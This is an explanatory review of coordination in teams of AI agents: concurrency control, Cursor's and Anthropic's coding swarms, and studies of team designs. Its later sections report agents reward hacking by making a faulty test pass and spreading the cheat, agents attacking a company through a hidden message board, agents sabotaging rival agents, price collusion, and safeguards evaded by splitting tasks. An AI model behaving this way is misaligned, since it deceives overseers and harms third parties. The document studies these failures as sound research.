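A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of them, geo. A canary is a trial copy of a service that has to match the original and later receives a small share of the traffic.

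| Time | Action | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| start | A lists the services | Three need repair |
| 4.5 s | B looks up geo's version | This (bad) version is the one to copy |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | All affected services now work |

Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad version. The canary wasn't running yet, so no alert would trigger until it received real traffic in the next release.

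If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found four bad services and repaired them all. The actual result matches neither order. Database researchers call a concurrent run serializable if the participants could have produced the same outcome by working one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues require this both for the final state and for everything each agent reads along the way.

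Splitting up the work in advance would not have prevented the error, which came from what the agents read. They never wrote to the same place, since agent A changed only existing services and agent B only created a new one. For program code, a common approach is to give each agent a private copy of the system and merge the copies later, but nobody can copy a live cluster this way.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the error entirely to timing and argue that a stronger model would have done the same. This is debatable, because A's final check listed the new canary and A decided it was outside its task. A more careful agent might have noticed the bad version at that point.

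### Why slow reasoning breaks locks and retries

Databases have two standard ways to make concurrent work serializable. With locking, a participant locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. Several participants can share a lock for reading, but a lock for writing excludes everyone else. With optimistic retry, each participant assumes there will be no conflict and works without locks. At the end, the system checks whether anything the participant read has changed. If so, the participant discards its work and starts again.

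Both methods add little overhead when the work takes milliseconds, but an agent may reason for minutes between reading a file and changing it. Suppose other agents change that file once every ten minutes on average. A 10-millisecond database operation has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of overlapping with a change, while an agent that takes five minutes has a 39% chance. Agents also read far more than they need, for example by listing an entire cluster to find one service, which multiplies the possible conflicts.

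In the canary example, locking led to the philosophers' deadlock. A's lock on the list of services stopped B from creating a new one, and B's lock on geo stopped A from repairing it. After about 16 seconds the system detected the circle and restarted B, which then had to wait for A to finish. The whole run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 for the two agents one after the other. With optimistic retry, B completed its task, failed the final check because A had changed three services that B had looked at, and threw away about 32 seconds of work. That run took 63.7 seconds. (Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also had trouble with locks in its teams of coding agents.)

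Both methods also need a way to hold back or reverse changes. A database can keep changes private until a transaction finishes, or cancel them, but changes to a live system take effect at once, and a payment or an email may be impossible to reverse.

### Notices instead of locks

CoAgent relies on something a database transaction cannot do, which is to judge whether a change matters and repair only what depended on it. It is a program through which all the agents' tool calls pass:

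1. Before the agents start, CoAgent assigns them a fixed order. The result should be the same as if they had worked in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, it gets the changes made so far by agents earlier in the order, but not those made by later ones.
3. Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice before its next step. That agent decides whether its plan is affected and, if so, repairs the affected part.
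4. If changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change and applies the earlier one first. Every tool that changes something therefore has to come with a way to undo it. An action that cannot be undone, such as a payment, has to wait until all earlier agents have finished.

In the canary example, A comes before B. When A repairs geo, B receives a notice, checks geo again and changes the canary's version, leaving the rest of its work as it was. The correction took 6.4 seconds, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds.

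Without a fixed order, notices can cause a livelock. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each then receives a notice about the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on without end. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and receives no notices. The second corrects y to 2, which is what it would have written if it had started after the first. The order works much like the priorities in PIBT, because it determines in advance which agent has to adapt to the other.

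### Results on ten conflicts

Lyu and colleagues took ten office and server tasks from existing benchmarks and designed a second task for each that would conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times per method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. The last three columns are averages over the ten pairs, with speed and token cost relative to running the agents one after the other:

| Method | Canary example | Speed | Token cost | Problems per run |
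|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s | 1 | 1 | none |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong result | about 1.5 | about 1 | see below |
| Locks | 53.1 s | 1.04 | well above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic retry | 63.7 s | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | 1.4 | 1.15 | 0.05 misjudged notices |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a correct state. Locks and optimistic retry made the results far more reliable but eliminated nearly all the time savings from working in parallel. CoAgent kept most of those savings, and its share of correct results was about 5% below that of agents working one after the other.

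The ten pairs are a stress test because the researchers built every one to conflict. The tasks in the original benchmarks never compete for the same object, so running them without coordination would have been fast and correct. Each test also involved only two agents.

### What CoAgent's guarantee depends on

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that a run is serializable once all agents have finished and dealt with their notices. It rests on three assumptions:

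- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, whatever the order of the tasks.
- Every action goes through a registered tool that correctly declares what it reads and changes, and an agent deals with each notice before it acts again. A person who changes the cluster by hand, or an agent with direct access to the command line, would break this assumption.
- An agent that receives a notice correctly decides whether it matters and repairs exactly what depended on the old information.

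The third assumption failed in 5 of the 100 runs, when an agent misjudged whether a notice affected its task. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make this mistake less often. But larger teams would exchange more notices. If agents had a 5% chance of misjudging each notice, a job with 20 notices would finish without a misjudgment only 36% of the time.

CoAgent provides weaker safety than a collision shield or a lock, both of which hold however badly the model behaves. Its central program fixes the order and delivers the notices, but leaves part of the repair to the model. However, CoAgent avoids the deadlocks that locks cause. Each agent waits only for agents earlier in the order, so agents can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. An agent that never finishes could still hold up a later agent's payment indefinitely.

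The second assumption takes work to satisfy, because most server agents type commands and nothing records what those commands read. CoAgent therefore includes a separate agent that builds tools on request, each with declared effects and, where possible, a way to undo them. Over 71 server tasks, given to one working agent at a time, the tool-building agent made 25 tools. Twelve of these change something, and all twelve came with a working undo. The agent that used the tools completed 63 of the 71 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with the plain command line.

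### When locks are affordable

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) found much lower costs for the classical methods. In the worst case, a team of three agents handling support tickets, locks raised the cost to about 1.6 times the normal level with GPT-4o and 2.2 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On two other workloads, locks added almost no cost with either model. A form of optimistic checking increased token use by about 8% on one workload and by no clearly measurable amount on most others.

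The two studies measured different things. In Khan's system, an agent reads, reasons and writes once per transaction, so a conflict wastes about one model call, whereas a conflict in the CoAgent tests could waste the work of a whole task. Khan's locking program also drops an operation if another agent holds the lock, so its overhead is low partly because the agents never completed some of the work. Both results suggest that designers who use locks or retries should keep each protected step short.

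### Are most team failures really concurrency failures?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency failures. In one example, a coding agent reads a file and starts writing a program that calls f_A, a function in that file. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function to func_A. Each agent does its job correctly, but the finished program calls a function that no longer exists. In another example, two agents edit different parts of the same file, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. Khan reproduced a real bug of the second kind in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

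Yang and colleagues call on developers to treat such conflicts as a basic design problem and to specify what agents may see of one another's unfinished work and how the system detects and reverses conflicts. They don't expect better models alone to solve the problem, because conflicts become more likely as teams grow, however good each agent is. They cite a team of coding agents that solved 63.3% of its tasks when each agent worked in its own copy of the code, but only 55.5% in a shared workspace, which was less than the 57.2% a single agent solved.

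Another piece of their evidence is much weaker. They blame outdated reads and inconsistent information for the 36.9% of failures classed as "inter-agent misalignment" in MAST, a catalogue of failures in agent teams. But according to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), that category covers conversations that start over, agents that drift off the task and agents that ignore what others tell them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes MAST as a catalogue of design faults such as ambiguous instructions and badly specified roles. Most of these problems could happen even if the agents took turns.

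Khan checked this directly by running a detector for outdated reads on the MAST recordings. It found none in the 600 runs it could process, about half of the total. Few of these runs involved agents that read and then changed the same information, so the conflict could rarely arise. When agents shared a workspace that all could edit, however, the detector found outdated reads in 90 of 100 runs, compared with none in 500 runs of teams without such a workspace.

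Many outdated reads are harmless. Khan replaced the information agents had read with the current version and checked whether their decisions changed. The decisions changed every time for an agent reviewing a shared document, about half the time for one resolving support tickets, and never for one writing the document. The concurrency argument is therefore strong for teams that edit shared files or operate live systems, but weak as an explanation of agent failures in general. Yang and colleagues themselves limit it to systems where agents can change shared information.

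Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, instead says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the bottleneck is social intelligence, and that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. DPBench provides some support for this view too, since Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 5% when it was instructed to predict what its neighbours would do. Better social skills would also help in the coding example, because the second agent could announce that it was renaming the function. But if the first agent is in the middle of several minutes of reasoning, it may not read the message before it finishes its program.

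## Teams of AI agents with and without a coordinator

A program like CoAgent can stop AI agents from spoiling one another's changes, but the team still has to decide who does what. Either a coordinator, an agent or program that divides the work and checks the results, can decide this, or the agents can settle it among themselves. The code-editor company Cursor tried both approaches on software projects that would take a human team months. Its engineer Wilson Lin described the first attempts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026.

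### Twenty agents and one shared file

At first, all agents had equal status. Each one opened a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task. But agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and some wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

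Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic retry. This was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts. The code kept changing for long periods without progress, much like a livelock. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, not the removal of the lock, since no agent was responsible for a hard problem from start to finish. A robot in standard path finding can't fail this way because it can't swap its assigned goal for an easier one.

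### Planners, workers and two bottlenecks

The next design gave agents separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers each completed one task at a time, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This let hundreds of agents work on one project. In about a week, they wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code, though Cursor never meant it for outside use and expected it to have faults.

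More central control did not always help. Cursor added an integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged all the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor then removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

A later account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a second overloaded coordinator, a lead agent that had to plan, assign tasks, review code and merge the results. It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early. In the final design, a planner can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part. Workers don't communicate with one another. Each works on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task.

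Cursor also had to give up some correctness to make progress. When it required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. It now tolerates a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin proposes a clean-up pass before each release. Tolerating errors is reasonable for code under development, where a later change can repair them, but a later change cannot undo a collision in a warehouse.

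### What a company report can show

Cursor's posts show that hundreds of agents can work on one code base for a week, and they describe failures that other designers can look for. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because Cursor changed its instructions along with the division of roles and published no repeated runs of each design. Lin writes that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software, so a team of equals with better prompts might have done better. The best-known figure is also approximate, since the second account says the twenty agents had the throughput of one to three agents. Cursor sells coding agents, so it has an interest in the result.

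A third account comes closer to a controlled test. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares an older and a newer version of Cursor's system on the same task, with the same models and the same time limit. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, and Cursor graded the result with a test suite that the agents did not know existed. After four hours, the newer version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models used, and the older one between 11% and 77%. The difference was most extreme with the model Grok 4.5:

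| Grok 4.5 runs | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Conflicts between changes | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The older version submitted changes about 70 times as fast as the newer one, so ranking the two by number of changes would have put the worse system first.

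Comparing the two versions shows how much can go wrong between several coordinators. It doesn't test whether a team needs a coordinator, because both versions had planners and workers. In the older version, planners that were unaware of one another built the same component more than once, and the project ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language. In the newer version, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves conflicting changes. Cursor introduced these fixes together with several others, so the test cannot show which mattered most.

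### Sixteen agents without a coordinator

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in which 16 agents without a coordinator wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. Locks probably worked better here than at Cursor because each agent locked only one task, not the list that every agent needed. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

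While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single large task, and the team got stuck because all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler, so each agent tested different files and found different bugs.

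No agent coordinated the others, but a person did part of that job by designing tests that divided the work. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the project proves a capability but doesn't show that teams should have 16 agents by default.

### A controlled comparison of five designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, held the tools, prompts and computing budget constant and varied the design:

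- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns subtasks and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, all agents discuss the task over several rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct messages between agents.

The current version of the study covers 260 configurations, which combine these designs with up to nine models on six benchmarks. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for three kinds of team, so a gain of 80.8% on financial research means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

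| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | not given |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

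Financial research is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up the budget.

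Decentralized teams did better than centralized ones on web browsing and workplace tasks, and their performance dropped less in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues attribute the browsing result to agents being able to follow many possible leads in parallel. Averaged over all six benchmarks, decentralized teams succeeded in 47.7% of cases, single agents in 46.6% and centralized teams in 46.3%. Only independent teams were clearly worse, at 37.0%.

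The study reports that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents, 7.8 in decentralized teams and 4.4 under a coordinator. These factors estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks the teams fail. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centralized teams 53.7%, and independent teams 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single-agent rate. The ranking of the factors suggests that someone should check answers before combining them, but a coordinator is only one way to do that.

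### Why the study predicts success poorly

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success from the model's capability, the number of tools, the size of the team and several measures of coordination. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula with only capability, tools and team size reaches an R² of 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little. One likely reason is that each measure has a single value per design, applied to all six benchmarks. A centralized team therefore has the same coordination values in finance, where it did very well, and in Minecraft, where it failed.

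The formula is better at ranking designs. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But these cases came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula predicts success rates poorly on a benchmark that was not used to fit it.

Designers should be similarly cautious about the study's main rule of thumb, which is that teams stop improving results once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Decentralized teams still did better than single agents on workplace tasks, where single agents solved 63%, and centralized teams did worse on command-line tasks, where single agents solved 34%. The term for this effect in the study's formula is also no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that accounts for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks.

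The experiments gave each run about 4,800 tokens on average, far fewer than Cursor's week-long runs used, and most teams had no more than four agents. They tested whether a team makes better use of a small fixed budget than one agent does. Cursor tested whether many agents, with far more computing power, could finish a project that was too much for one. A team that does no better than one agent on a small budget can still finish such a project with a much larger one.

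### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

AI agents read one another's work and may copy what they find, whereas robots can block one another but do not change one another's rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

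Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code for particular test inputs and had to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

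Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The rejected code remained in the record and still showed how to pass the test. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting it would stop the spread. A teammate's warning worked much better if it came early. When the warning was about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning was about an accepted one.

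The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

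Two results show that the spread has limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Most of the experiments used one other model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the 94% is not a rate for AI agents in general.

Similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheater. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, described by tbreak, the agents solved 37 mathematical problems honestly before one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and the agents used it to pass the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, but they had no way to stop the rest.

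Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a more serious case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agents shared methods through a hidden message board, and one agent, in its reasoning, cited its peers' actions as grounds to continue. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less inclined to refuse such tasks, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen under normal safeguards.

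### Tasks without a map

A path-finding planner such as Conflict-Based Search is given a complete graph and a goal for every robot. But a team of agents building software has to work out the parts of the task, and how they depend on one another, as it works. Cursor's first browser had a structure that could not be extended into a full browser, and Lin blames the original instructions.

Progress is also harder to measure in software. The warehouse planner RHCR can count the robots that are getting closer to their goals, but a software project has no equivalent measure of distance. Tests are the usual substitute, and Carlini found that they had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Vaid's agents solved the wrong problem because one test was wrong.

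Finding the cause of a failure in a team of AI agents is also difficult. Many rounds can pass between an invented fact or a misdirected message and the first visible failure, whereas the robots, cell and time involved in a collision on a grid are known. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, conclude that tracing such a failure by hand to the responsible agent and step is impractical for long runs.

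### A coordinator that can be wrong

Conflict-Based Search produces a collision-free plan if its map is right. A language model acting as coordinator cannot guarantee this, and its mistakes carry the coordinator's authority. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when their instructions lacked that sentence. None of these agents had seen a cheat. A coordinator that announces a careless rule or approves one bad result can therefore mislead a whole team.

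A second agent can check the first, but agents built on the same model may miss the same errors, just as identical robotaxis share faults. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything and that reviewers with different information or different models complemented one another. Still, Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat even though it ran on the same model as the workers, so an agent may recognise violations in another agent's code that it would commit in its own.

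A coordinator's main advantage is that it can bring all the information together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were spread among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A coordinator that receives only its workers' summaries may lose this advantage if the summaries omit the decisive fact.

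Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference when Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game. Teams with and without a chief executive all produced bad games.

The evidence conflicts on whether the coordinator or the workers should get the stronger model. In Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong coordinator. Cursor's teams of expensive planners and cheap workers eventually passed the full SQLite test suite at a fraction of the cost of using an expensive model throughout. The results may differ because a web-browsing worker has to recognise the right page, whereas a worker following a detailed plan for a database has less to decide.

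### Agents with different owners

A single owner can impose a plan on its agents, change their instructions or shut them down. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Cursor's planners operate in the first setting. A shared environment could have a coordinator, much as a junction manager serves cars with many owners, but only for agents that accept its decisions. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to appoint a coordinator.

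*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals get in one another's way, as in nearly every deadlock between robots. Conflict and collusion have no counterpart in standard path finding, which assumes one cooperative fleet.

Anthropic produced a conflict between three copies of a model by giving them access to the same server and telling each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, sometimes disguising these programs as a rival's own software. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.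 In most runs with two older models, the conflict either ended by force or did not end. No plan satisfies all three instructions, so a better planner could not have helped. Someone with authority over the agents had to change their instructions.

Agents that collude coordinate well, but at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each instructed to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Messages, which helped the dining philosophers share forks, here helped the sellers overcharge. Sellers without a private channel still overcharged, by matching prices to the penny through the public listings.

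Checking each agent separately can also miss what a group does. Hammond and colleagues, quoted by Anderson, warned of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual" agent. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers got past the safeguards by having Claude divide the operation into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other Claude agents. All the agents ran on one company's models, so that company could at least piece the operation together afterwards. If the hackers had spread the subtasks across several providers, each provider would have seen only its own share. A collision shield avoids the weakness of separate checks because it checks the joint move of the whole fleet.
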